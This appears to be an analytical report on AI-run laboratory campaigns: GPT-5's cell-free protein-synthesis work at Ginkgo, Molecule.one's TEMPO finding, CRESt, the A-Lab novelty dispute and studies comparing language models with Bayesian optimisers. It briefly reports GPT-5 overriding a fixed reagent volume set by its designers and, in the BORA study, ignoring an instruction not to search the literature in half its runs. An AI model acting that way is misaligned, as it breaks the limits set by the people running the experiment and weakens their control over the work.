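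Ginkgo's laboratory is made of carts, each with one instrument and a robotic arm that moves plates between the instrument and a track. One machine dispensed the base mixture, another used sound to transfer tiny droplets of the reagents GPT-5 had chosen, and others added the DNA and the extract. The plates usually then sat at 30 °C for 20 hours before an instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. Software sent the resulting titres back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries explaining its reasoning, and designed the next plates.

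The work still required people. According to the staff list, two Ginkgo employees wrote the Catalyst protocols, eight prepared, loaded and unloaded the machines, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Others made the extract, the DNA and the stock solutions.

#### The two flawed plates

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates they ran in the campaign's six steps. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of base mixture to make room for more reagents, which took the total above 20 microlitres. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this from happening again. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Of the reagents on the model's list, every well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose, and no well made any protein.

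OpenAI's Joy Jiao described what may be the first of these errors in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. After the model gained access to new reagents, it set the amount of water to a negative number to fit in as many of them as possible. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the error and ran the experiments at a slightly larger volume.

The error rate of two in 480, or 0.4%, is for the model and the schema together. GPT-5 alone made mistakes more often. Some of its designs failed validation, so the team had it generate twice as many as they needed. The rate also excludes recipes that were valid but bad.

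### Six steps in six months

The campaign had six rounds, which Smith and colleagues number from 0 to 5. People changed something important in most of them.

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no example recipes or results; people later reformulated some stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | People began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
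| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New plasmid and better extract; internet access, a computer and analysis software; the previous record's preprint; more detailed data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | People selected designs with a new scoring rubric |

In Step 0 the model had only what it had learned in training. Jiao told Scientific American that both companies were somewhat surprised when the first results showed any protein at all. GPT-5 wrote in its notebook entries that copies of the same recipe differed too much, with standard deviations above 40% of the mean. In response, Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that formed solid particles. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%.

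Step 1 produced cheaper recipes with similar titres. GPT-5 kept proposing so many reagents that weren't on its list that the team asked it to rank them. People bought the ones they could find and made them available in Steps 2 and 3. The model used them sparingly at first, but costs fell again and titres rose.

The largest improvement came in Step 3, when people changed almost everything at once. They switched to a different plasmid (the ring of DNA that carries the gene) and improved how they prepared the extract. They gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the preprint in which Olsen and colleagues described the record recipe. They also began sending it details such as dispensing errors and actual incubation times, which could be as long as 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Many of the new recipes achieved a lower cost in 384-well plates than the earlier record.

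Step 4 is better evidence that the loop itself worked. Smith and colleagues report no new materials or tools of that importance between Steps 3 and 4, but GPT-5 found recipes with lower costs and higher titres. However, any method that tried another 4,244 recipes and kept the best would probably have produced some improvement. Step 5 raised titres again at a similar cost per litre.

The team also tried three ways of choosing which valid designs to run. In Steps 0 to 2, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs. In Steps 3 and 4 they used no scores, and in Step 5 the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. Top recipes came both from designs the second model had scored high and from designs it had scored low, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4. The campaign therefore gives little evidence that one language model can pick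 out another's best experiments in this field.

#### 29,527 recipes or 36,000

Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 distinct recipes for the six steps, and more than 580 plates, 36,000 recipes and almost 150,000 data points for all the work over the six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the larger total to the six steps. The smaller total is the better figure for the optimisation campaign, although the recipe counts for the individual steps add up to 28,008 rather than 29,527. The plate counts do add up to 480.

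The campaign took six months, including two for Steps 3 to 5, because there were hundreds of plates to run and people had to test stock solutions, buy reagents and prepare new DNA and extract. GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a batch of data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American, and the usual incubation took 20 hours, so six rounds of these two stages alone would fit into a week.

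### How much protein the recipes made

The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. After Step 3, the team began retesting promising recipes in 96-well plates, which the robots handled, and in the 2-millilitre tubes that Olsen and colleagues had used. The reaction needs oxygen to keep producing energy, and oxygen reaches the liquid more easily in a tube, where the reaction has about five times as much surface area per unit of volume as in a 384-well plate.

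| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Titre in tubes (g/L) | Titre in 96-well plates (g/L) | Titre in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record (Olsen and colleagues) | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | – | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest in tubes | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| Best balance across vessels | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 1.52 ± 0.32 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| Later tested on other proteins | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 1.28 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |

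In tubes, the cheapest recipe made 27% more protein than the previous record, but it made barely more in the 384-well plates where the robots ran their search. The $430 recipe made almost three times as much protein as the record in plates, so a laboratory that runs its reactions in plates has good reason to prefer it. However, its eight replicates varied widely, and Smith and colleagues estimated the record's plate titre from a graph in the earlier paper.

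Titres are much lower in plates, so protein made in them costs far more than $422 per gram. Dividing the cost of a litre by the plate titre gives roughly $6,700 per gram for the previous record, $4,400 for the cheapest new recipe and $1,800 for the balanced one. OpenAI presents the recipes that tolerate low oxygen as one of the campaign's main results, and they may be more useful to robotic laboratories than the record in tubes.

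These figures are ingredient costs, not retail prices. They use the prices in Olsen and colleagues and leave out labour and equipment. Ginkgo Bioworks also sells a kit based on this work, the *CFPS Economy kit*, at a list price of $90. It developed the kit's reagent mix with OpenAI.

#### Twelve other proteins

GPT-5 optimised its recipes only for sfGFP, a protein that folds easily. To see whether the results carried over, the team tried to make twelve other proteins with the $466 recipe. Six reached a high enough concentration to show up on a gel, which separates proteins by size. A more sensitive test detected nine of the twelve.

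Olsen and colleagues had tested their recipe more thoroughly. It produced all 15 therapeutic proteins they tried, after they adapted the mixture for proteins that need certain chemical bonds. Two other institutions that prepared the recipe themselves got titres within about 9%. The two teams used different proteins, so their success rates aren't comparable, but the evidence that the older recipe works elsewhere is much stronger.

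### Where the 40% came from

The saving comes from a lower cost per litre and a higher titre, and the published figures are enough to work out how much each contributes. The calculation below is this report's own.

At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, a litre of the new reaction costs about $1,283. A litre of the old one cost $1,676 and made 2.4 grams. The improvement in cost per gram is therefore the product of two factors:

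698 / 422 ≈ (1,676 / 1,283) × (3.04 / 2.4)

1.65 ≈ 1.31 × 1.27

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.50 ≈ 0.27 + 0.24, so the lower cost per litre accounts for a little over half of the gain and the higher titre for the rest. The lower cost per litre alone would have cut the cost to about $535 per gram, and the higher titre alone to about $550.

Most of the fall in cost per litre came from extract and DNA, which were outside GPT-5's control. The total cost fell by $393 per litre. Reagents fell from $143 to about $79 ($26 per gram times 3.04 grams per litre), a saving of $64, which leaves $329, or 84%, for extract and DNA. Extract went from 30% of the volume in the old recipe to 25% in the new ones, a cut of 17%. The concentration of DNA fell from 8.7 to 5 nanomolar, a cut of 42%. The combined cost of the two ingredients fell by 21%, which is in the range expected if the smaller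 amounts explain the saving.

Smith and colleagues' methods section gives 25% extract and 5 nanomolar DNA as the standard for all reactions unless otherwise noted, and the machines added the same volume of each to every well. In a sample notebook entry in the supplement, GPT-5 groups the results from wells with 5 microlitres of extract and calls them "most comparable to the requested format". This wording suggests that the amount was part of the request and that some other experiments had used different amounts.

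GPT-5 also contributed to the saving by finding reagents that worked well with less extract. Reducing the extract alone may reduce the amount of protein a reaction makes, and Olsen and colleagues found their recipe more sensitive to the amount of extract than an older standard recipe. But the calculation shows that much of the gain depended on a decision to economise on the two most expensive ingredients, which Olsen and colleagues had kept fixed while they searched for cheaper reagents.

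The comparison also depends on the vessel. When Olsen and colleagues ran their recipe in a small reactor supplied with pure oxygen, the titre rose to 3.7 grams per litre. At $1,676 per litre, the cost was about $453 per gram, excluding the oxygen and the reactor. That closes most of the gap to $422 without changing the recipe. GPT-5's recipes might also improve in such a reactor.

### How much to credit to GPT-5

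GPT-5 chose the amounts of reagents, and its contribution is easiest to see there. Reagent cost per gram fell by 57%, from $60 to $26. The cheapest recipe uses about 20% as much of three costly RNA building blocks as the old one, and replaces a fourth building block, GMP, with a little guanine. The model started from scratch, read thousands of noisy results and proposed plate designs that nearly always ran.

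The originality of the recipes is harder to judge. Jewett told *Nature* that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to the old one and that it is hard to know how much the published work helped (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). Olsen and colleagues, for instance, had already described replacing GMP with guanine, which works together with ribose. Jewett still told *Scientific American* that the result was "a pretty big deal".

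Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty points out that before GPT-5 had access to the preprint, it suggested replacing nucleoside triphosphates, an expensive form of RNA's building blocks, with cheaper monophosphates. This swap was central to the earlier record. Buntz counts the suggestion among the strongest evidence that the model did more than search through combinations. The suggestion shows that GPT-5 could apply relevant biochemistry, but the model could have learned the idea in training, since several of the older published recipes that Olsen and colleagues compared already used monophosphates.

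GPT-5 also made general observations from the data. In Step 5, for example, recipes with spermidine had a median titre of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. Smith and colleagues consider such observations plausible but in need of further experiments. GPT-5 had not assigned spermidine at random, so the recipes that contained it may have been better in other ways. The cheapest recipe overall contains no spermidine.

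The biggest gap in the evidence is that the campaign had no comparison arm. No Bayesian optimiser or team of biologists was given the same extract, plasmid and number of plates. The results also did not include a test of the old recipe in Ginkgo's extract. The baseline figures of $698 and 2.39 grams per litre were published by Olsen and colleagues, whose laboratory used a different extract and its own method of calibrating brightness. Some of the 27% rise in titre could therefore reflect better extract.

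GPT-5 also tested 24 times as many recipes as Olsen and colleagues. With four copies of each recipe at 20 microlitres per copy, the campaign used about 2.4 litres of reaction mixture, compared with 37 millilitres for the earlier project. Smith and colleagues believe that a campaign of this scale and speed would have been impossible without a laboratory driven by a language model. The robots clearly made the scale possible, but the campaign did not test whether the model was needed to choose the recipes.

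A fairly cheap experiment would settle part of this. It would compare the old and new recipes side by side in tubes, using the same batch of extract and testing each recipe at both the old and the new amounts of extract and DNA. A team without its own robots could at least compare the recipes in plates at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, which opened to outside researchers in March 2026 with prices starting at $39 per run. An outside test would be especially useful because all the authors worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which also paid for the research.

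### GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's Maria

Ginkgo and OpenAI gave GPT-5 a goal, a list of ingredients and a measure of success. In a campaign with the chemistry company Molecule.one, GPT-5.4 had the freer task of finding a way to improve one of several important types of reaction. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the three months from the first prompt on 4 March to when the team sent its results to outside experts.

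#### How the idea was chosen

Scientists prompted GPT-5.4 with instructions on what to look for and how to grade proposals. The model then generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Human chemists read the few ranked highest and picked four for the laboratory.

The most promising of the four concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which joins a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another. Chemists value the reaction because many medicines contain such bonds, but it works poorly when the nitrogen belongs to a primary sulfonamide, a group of atoms related to parts of many cancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. Given the general aim of improving Chan–Lam coupling, GPT-5.4 identified this weakness itself and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. OpenAI reports that the chemists found the suggestion surprising.

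Molecule.one's system, Maria, combines an AI agent with a laboratory that runs thousands of very small reactions. Maria turned the proposal into detailed experiments, carried them out, analysed the raw data and returned the results to GPT-5.4. People made small corrections to the plans. The largest ruled out the solvent DMSO, which they feared would react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison.

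#### What the reactions showed

Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The first compared ten oxidants across many pairs of starting materials, and TEMPO stood out. The system then proposed a narrower second round to follow up. This round showed that 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, a much cheaper relative, worked almost as well.

A reaction's yield is the amount of product it makes as a share of the most it could make. With the optimised conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, a relative gain of about half, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (the partners that supply the carbon) and 83% of the sulfonamides. Nearly two-thirds of the reactions still yielded 30% or less, so chemists who need a particular molecule may often have to find another route.

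Very small reactions can give misleading results, so human chemists repeated 14 representative pairs by hand at ordinary laboratory scale. The yield increased for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight. This evidence is stronger than the GPT-5 campaign's evidence for its 40% figure, because Maria's before-and-after yields came from one laboratory and people confirmed the effect with a different method. But 14 pairs is a small sample, and no independent laboratory had reproduced the work when OpenAI published it. Four outside chemists had read the preprint, and OpenAI took their assessments as support for its view that the finding was new.

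#### Why "near-autonomous"

OpenAI avoids calling the system fully autonomous because people made important decisions throughout. They wrote the prompts used to steer and grade the proposals, chose four from the shortlist, corrected the experimental plans, prepared reagents and consumables, and repeated the key reactions. People also kept control of the physical laboratory, partly to guard against harmful chemistry.

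According to OpenAI, experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved one, with analysis still under way. How the four proposals were chosen matters most for judging the model, because expert chemists selected them from the top of a list of thousands. The success rate for unscreened proposals could be much lower than three out of four. It would help to know how often a chemist's own ideas succeed in the same laboratory, or how often the model's proposals succeed when people pick from the shortlist at random.

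GPT-5.4 contributed at a more valuable point than GPT-5 did in its campaign. GPT-5.4 supplied the idea of trying mild oxidants with primary sulfonamides. Once someone has that idea, a plain screen of ten mild oxidants would probably find TEMPO without help from a language model. GPT-5.4 also proposed the follow-up experiments that led to the cheaper additive.

### CRESt

CRESt (Copilot for Real-world Experimental Scientists), an earlier system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chooses recipes mainly by Bayesian optimisation. *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the system and its use in the search for a better catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, a salt of formic acid.

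Mixtures of many metals have far too many possible recipes to test, and an ordinary optimiser starts with no information about any of them. CRESt uses AI models to convert scientific text, chemical compositions and microscope images into lists of numbers, which help narrow the search to a more promising region. The optimiser then picks recipes within that region, and robots make and test them. Cameras monitor the equipment, and when something goes wrong, a model that can interpret images suggests causes and corrections.

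Over three months, CRESt explored more than 900 compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. Its best catalyst combined eight metals and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Like the cost of sfGFP, this figure combines two gains. A catalyst can improve it by producing more power or by containing less precious metal, so it doesn't measure the gain in power alone.

CRESt uses a language model's knowledge from the literature to set the boundaries of the search, then chooses the exact values with a statistical method designed for that task. GPT-5, by contrast, had to use its knowledge of biochemistry to specify the volumes for every recipe.

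### Protein designs tested by outside companies

Both OpenAI campaigns relied on measurements by companies with a stake in the result. In a later project from 2026, Anthropic had two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, independently make and test proteins designed by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. The proteins were intended to bind to 15 targets, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed binders for 14 of them.

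Here the models mainly did computational work, running specialised protein-design programs, which usually takes an expert days or weeks. The count of 14 is by target, so it doesn't give the share of individual designs that worked. Anthropic notes that testing designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. At that pace, a model gets far fewer chances to learn from its failures than GPT-5 did with plates that were ready to read after 20 hours.

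## What a re-examination of A-Lab's results found

A-Lab is an autonomous laboratory for inorganic powders at Berkeley Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists elsewhere re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026 the A-Lab team published a correction that confirmed 36 products, left four undecided, and changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the article's title.

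A-Lab's software had to identify what the robots had made. This is harder than measuring the amount of a known protein, which is all the instruments had to do in Ginkgo's campaign with GPT-5.

### How A-Lab chose and made its targets

The team searched the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties, for compounds predicted to be stable or nearly stable. They kept those missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals. They then excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, compositions that appeared in a handbook or a large collection of published recipes, and compounds likely to react with air. From the remaining 146 candidates, they chose targets whose ingredients were readily available.

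A machine-learning model trained on published procedures proposed up to five recipes for each target. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, an example in Szymanski and colleagues' supplement, the model found a similar compound that contained barium instead of nickel and copied its recipe, replacing barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second model suggested the temperature. Unlike GPT-5, both models could do little besides this task.

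Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace for four hours, ground up the result and placed it in an X-ray instrument. If the software estimated that the target made up half of the sample or less, another program chose a new recipe. This program recorded which pairs of substances reacted and what they formed, so that it could skip recipes that would fail in the same way.

The program worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes formed two intermediate compounds that would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom by reacting further. The program then tried a different combination of iron oxide and phosphate, which formed an intermediate that would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom. The resulting sample was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

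The team reported 41 successes from 58 targets, or 71%. People then reground or reheated samples from the failed attempts and obtained two more compounds.

### How a diffraction pattern can mislead

A crystal contains layers of atoms that repeat at regular distances. When X-rays hit a powder, the layers reflect them strongly only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance after which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument records a series of peaks, usually plotted against 2θ. Their positions give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain.

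A-Lab's software compared each pattern with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. A neural network suggested which substances were present. A second program then checked the suggestion by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed mixture should produce and adjusts details such as the amount of each substance until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

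R<sub>wp</sub> = √[ Σ w(y − c)² / Σ wy² ]

where y is the measured intensity at each angle, c is the calculated intensity, and w gives more weight to the more precise measurements. Lower scores are better.

A low score shows that the proposed mixture can fit the data, but a different mixture might fit just as well. The score also doesn't weight mismatches by their importance. A small missing peak may rule out the target but affect the score no more than slightly wrong peak shapes elsewhere. A-Lab's refinement program learned to lower this score in as few steps as possible. The team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and evaluated it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

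Disorder makes the problem worse, because a predicted compound may look new when chemists already know its disordered version. In an ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because its calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position.

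X-ray diffraction can distinguish ordered Mg₃NiO₄ from the disordered form. In the ordered crystal, layers whose only metal is magnesium alternate with layers that contain both magnesium and nickel, and the sequence repeats every 4.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives a peak at 21.1°. In the disordered crystal, all the layers have the same average composition, and reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at that angle. A-Lab's diffraction pattern has no peak at 21.1°.

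The size of the crystal's repeating unit also points to a disordered mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. The sample's value is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected if nickel had randomly replaced a quarter of the magnesium. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades.

### The critique

These observations about Mg₃NiO₄ come from Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The group, from Princeton University and University College London, examined all 43 claimed products, including the two that people had helped to make. It found four kinds of error among the 36 samples that A-Lab had classed as mostly target:

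| Error | Samples affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Some samples had several of these errors, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, A-Lab's fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of them unreacted ingredients.

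In other cases, the X-ray measurements could not show whether A-Lab's product was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted ordered compound Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and its known disordered version have nearly identical patterns. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal ordering is at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

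Such patterns don't show that the ordered compound is absent, either. Leeman and colleagues prefer the explanation that requires only known compounds, and they put the burden of proof on whoever claims a discovery. Their conclusion that A-Lab found nothing new therefore rests partly on a lack of evidence for new compounds. They also had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive.

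According to the re-examination, A-Lab probably made three of the predicted compounds, CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which gives a success rate of 5%. That figure includes Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which formed only when people repeated the experiment at a higher temperature.

### The reply and the 2026 correction

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, had posted a first analysis on X soon after the article appeared. Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, Ceder presented additional data to support the claimed compounds but agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better. Ceder wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

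The formal correction came two years later. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the work. They found that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes and that the other four were inconclusive. The correction starts from 40 successes rather than 41 because they removed a compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, that they had mistakenly included in the training data.

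| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 58 | The original targets |
| 57 | The targets without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| 43 | All the products claimed in 2023, including two that needed human help |
| 41 | The products A-Lab was said to have made by itself |
| 40 | Those 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| 36, in the correction | Those 40 without the four inconclusive cases |
| 36, in the critique | The 43 without seven samples in which the target was less than half the weight |

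The two groups of 36 contain different compounds. The PubMed Central copy of the corrected article still includes the claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in a summary line.

The correction and the critique seem to contradict each other partly because they address different questions. Szymanski and colleagues now state that they count a product as a success whether it is ordered or partly disordered. If a sample contains the disordered version of a target, they can therefore count it as a success while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound.

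The two groups disagree about the samples with poor fits. The A-Lab team reports that each of its 36 successes can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. It had the original data, so its new fits deserve more weight than fits to reconstructed graphs. But the team was judging its own work, and diffraction alone can leave the composition uncertain. Measuring the elements in individual grains of the disputed samples would be a stronger test. For one target, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, Leeman and colleagues cite another group's work, which found a crystal structure different from the predicted one.

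The correction supports A-Lab's claim to be a productive automated laboratory. Recipes based on the literature yielded 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds. The equipment was also fairly reliable, with faults in about 3.9% of operations over 18 months and 2,455 samples. The team concedes that the success rate was 63%, not 71%, and that many samples contain prominent by-products. It also concedes that its claims of novelty could be misinterpreted, and explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article, in which the team wrote that, to its knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports.

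### When the software names the wrong product

By the team's own count, in four of 40 cases (10%) A-Lab's software reported a success that the data could not establish. This figure excludes any targets the software failed to detect, so it is not the overall error rate.

In a closed loop, a wrong identification can also affect later experiments. A-Lab's record of reactions includes some that produce Ba₂ZrSnO₆ and KMn₃O₆, two products that Leeman and colleagues dispute. If those entries are wrong, the program could skip a recipe that would have worked. More experiments would not necessarily correct the record, since the same software would interpret the results.

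Leeman and colleagues point out that if people checked every pattern, the robotic laboratory might be no faster than a traditional one. They recommend that software test whether known compounds, including disordered ones, explain the data as well as the target does, and they also recommend measuring composition. Szymanski and colleagues likewise propose adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. These checks would still be needed if a language model replaced A-Lab's programs, because agents also make mistakes when they analyse data.

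### New compared with what?

A correctly identified product may still not be new. CaFe₂P₂O₉, the one compound Leeman and colleagues found no fault with, was apparently unreported when the A-Lab team submitted its article in May 2023. Later that year, mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite. Researchers had published MnAgO₂ in 2007, but the ICSD did not list its structure until 2021. Whether these compounds count as discoveries depends on the date and on whether they are compared with a database, the whole literature or nature. The same question applies to the reaction conditions from Molecule.one's campaign.

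A similar dispute concerns GNoME, Google DeepMind's database of predicted materials. Critics objected that many of its entries are known structures with different elements substituted. According to 404 Media, Google replied that this was partly intentional and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials.

The corrected supplement lists publications on the same or a closely related material for 44 of A-Lab's 57 targets and none for the other 13. A-Lab reported making 38 of the 44, but only four of the 13. (These totals include the inconclusive products and the two that needed human help.) Leeman and colleagues considered the original fits for three of those four too poor to be evidence, and the predicted pattern of the fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, is almost identical to that of a known compound.

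One likely reason for the difference is that chemists are most likely to have already made the compounds that form easily in a furnace. A-Lab's 63% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it would succeed with unfamiliar materials.

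## Do language models choose better experiments than standard optimisers?

GPT-5's campaign at Ginkgo had no comparison arm, but other researchers have given language models and Bayesian optimisers the same problem and number of experiments. The language models often find good conditions sooner. Whether they still lead at the end depends on the problem and the quality of the optimiser. These comparisons used simulations or recorded measurements, since repeating a real campaign 20 times would be very expensive.

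### BORA, a hybrid of the two methods

The University of Liverpool group that built the mobile robotic chemist has published one of the most detailed comparisons. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested BORA (Bayesian Optimisation Research Assistant), which switches between a language model and a Bayesian optimiser.

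In the main tests, the language model chose the first five batches of ten experiments. For each of the next ten batches, BORA used a computed "trust score" to pick one of three actions:

- The optimiser chooses the batch by itself.
- The language model proposes its own experiments, with a hypothesis for each group. BORA does this when progress has stalled and the optimiser is very uncertain.
- The optimiser generates candidates, and the language model picks the most promising.

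The main problem was to find the mixture that makes hydrogen from water fastest. The ten variables were the amounts of a catalyst, three dyes, two bases, salt, two surfactants and the amino acid L-cysteine. The team took the results from a statistical model fitted to 1,027 earlier laboratory experiments instead of doing new ones, so they could run each method 20 times.

| Language model (all from 2025) | With the optimiser: average best rate, as a share of the maximum | Runs that reached the maximum | Without the optimiser: average best rate | Runs that reached the maximum |
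|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 71% | 1 of 20 | 69% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 2 of 20 | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 0 of 20 | 75% | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 9 of 20 | 75% | 1 of 20 |
| o3 | 89% | 4 of 20 | 92% | 9 of 20 |
| None | 41% | 0 of 20 | – | – |

The hybrids were ahead of the optimiser alone from the start, and after 25 experiments they had reached 26% to 44% of the maximum rate, compared with its 2%. But the optimiser added little to the language models. Only GPT-5 clearly did better with the optimiser, mostly because some of its runs without it went badly. For o3, the difference was three percentage points, about the same as its standard error.

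The second problem was a simulated game of pétanque, in which the player throws a ball at a target. It had seven variables, including speed, angle and spin, and a perfect throw scored 100. Over 20 runs the optimiser alone averaged 53, the three hybrids tested averaged 94 to 99, and o3 alone averaged 99.5. Tiny changes in a throw can ruin the score, which makes the game hard for an optimiser with no built-in physics.

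#### How fair was the test?

In the hydrogen problem, the optimiser picked its first 50 recipes at random, while the language models could apply what they knew about chemistry. To remove this advantage, the team gave o3 and the optimiser the same 50 initial results. o3 still did better, reaching 87% of the maximum by the end, compared with 42% for the optimiser.

One likely reason is that the language model can treat the dyes as a group. The optimiser has to discover separately that each of the three slows the reaction, whereas o3 concluded from early results that dyes in general were harmful.

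The gap also depended on the batch size. When the methods chose one experiment at a time instead of ten, the optimiser reached 67% of the maximum, up from 41%, while o3 alone reached 95%, up from 92%. Cissé and colleagues note that other versions of Bayesian optimisation might do better. One designed for problems with many variables beat the standard version in batches of ten, but it reached only 35% when choosing one experiment at a time.

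The group had also published its work on this reaction in 2020, and the language models sometimes found the article online. Telling GPT-5 not to search the literature made little difference to its average result, but it followed this instruction throughout in only half of the runs.

When the team attached the 2020 article to GPT-5's instructions, the hybrid's rate after 25 experiments rose from 26% to 65% of the maximum, but its final rate fell from 88% to 77%, and none of the 20 runs found the best mixture. The article described salt as not worth adding, but later experiments showed that it helped. Prior knowledge can therefore speed up the start of a search but also lead it away from the best answer.

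### Do language models learn from the results?

A language model might choose good experiments purely from what it learned in training. Researchers can check this by shuffling the results they give it. For example, if the model tests 100 genes and ten have an effect, they tell it that a random ten did. If the model still chooses experiments just as well, it can't be learning much from the real results.

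*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) used this test on an agent that picks which genes to disable in cells, with recorded results from five gene datasets. Shuffling the results made almost no difference, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which used recorded images of cells to find genes that affect a particular visible feature. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) used records of 20 gene screens and withheld the results instead of shuffling them.

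| Model | Measure | True results | Results withheld | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average hits, five gene datasets | 53 | – | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average hits, ten image features | 21.8 | 20.1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average hits, ten image features | 29.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | Hits relative to random choice, 20 screens | 4.00 | 3.65 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hits relative to random choice, 20 screens | 4.71 | 4.38 | – |

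Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, clearly used the results. It found 44% more genes when given true results than when given none, and false results made it slightly worse. Sonnet 4.5 gained little, partly because about 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the library and the software replaced them with random ones. Some earlier models may have failed the test for similar reasons.

The harness also contributed to Sonnet 4.6's improvement. After each round, it gave the model the most common opening letters among the names of successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so this was a strong hint about which genes to try next.

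In the gene screens, giving the two models true results improved their performance by only 8% to 10%. Most of their advantage over random choice came from prior knowledge. Their training data may even have included descriptions of some of these screens, since the screens date from after 2021 and the models from 2026.

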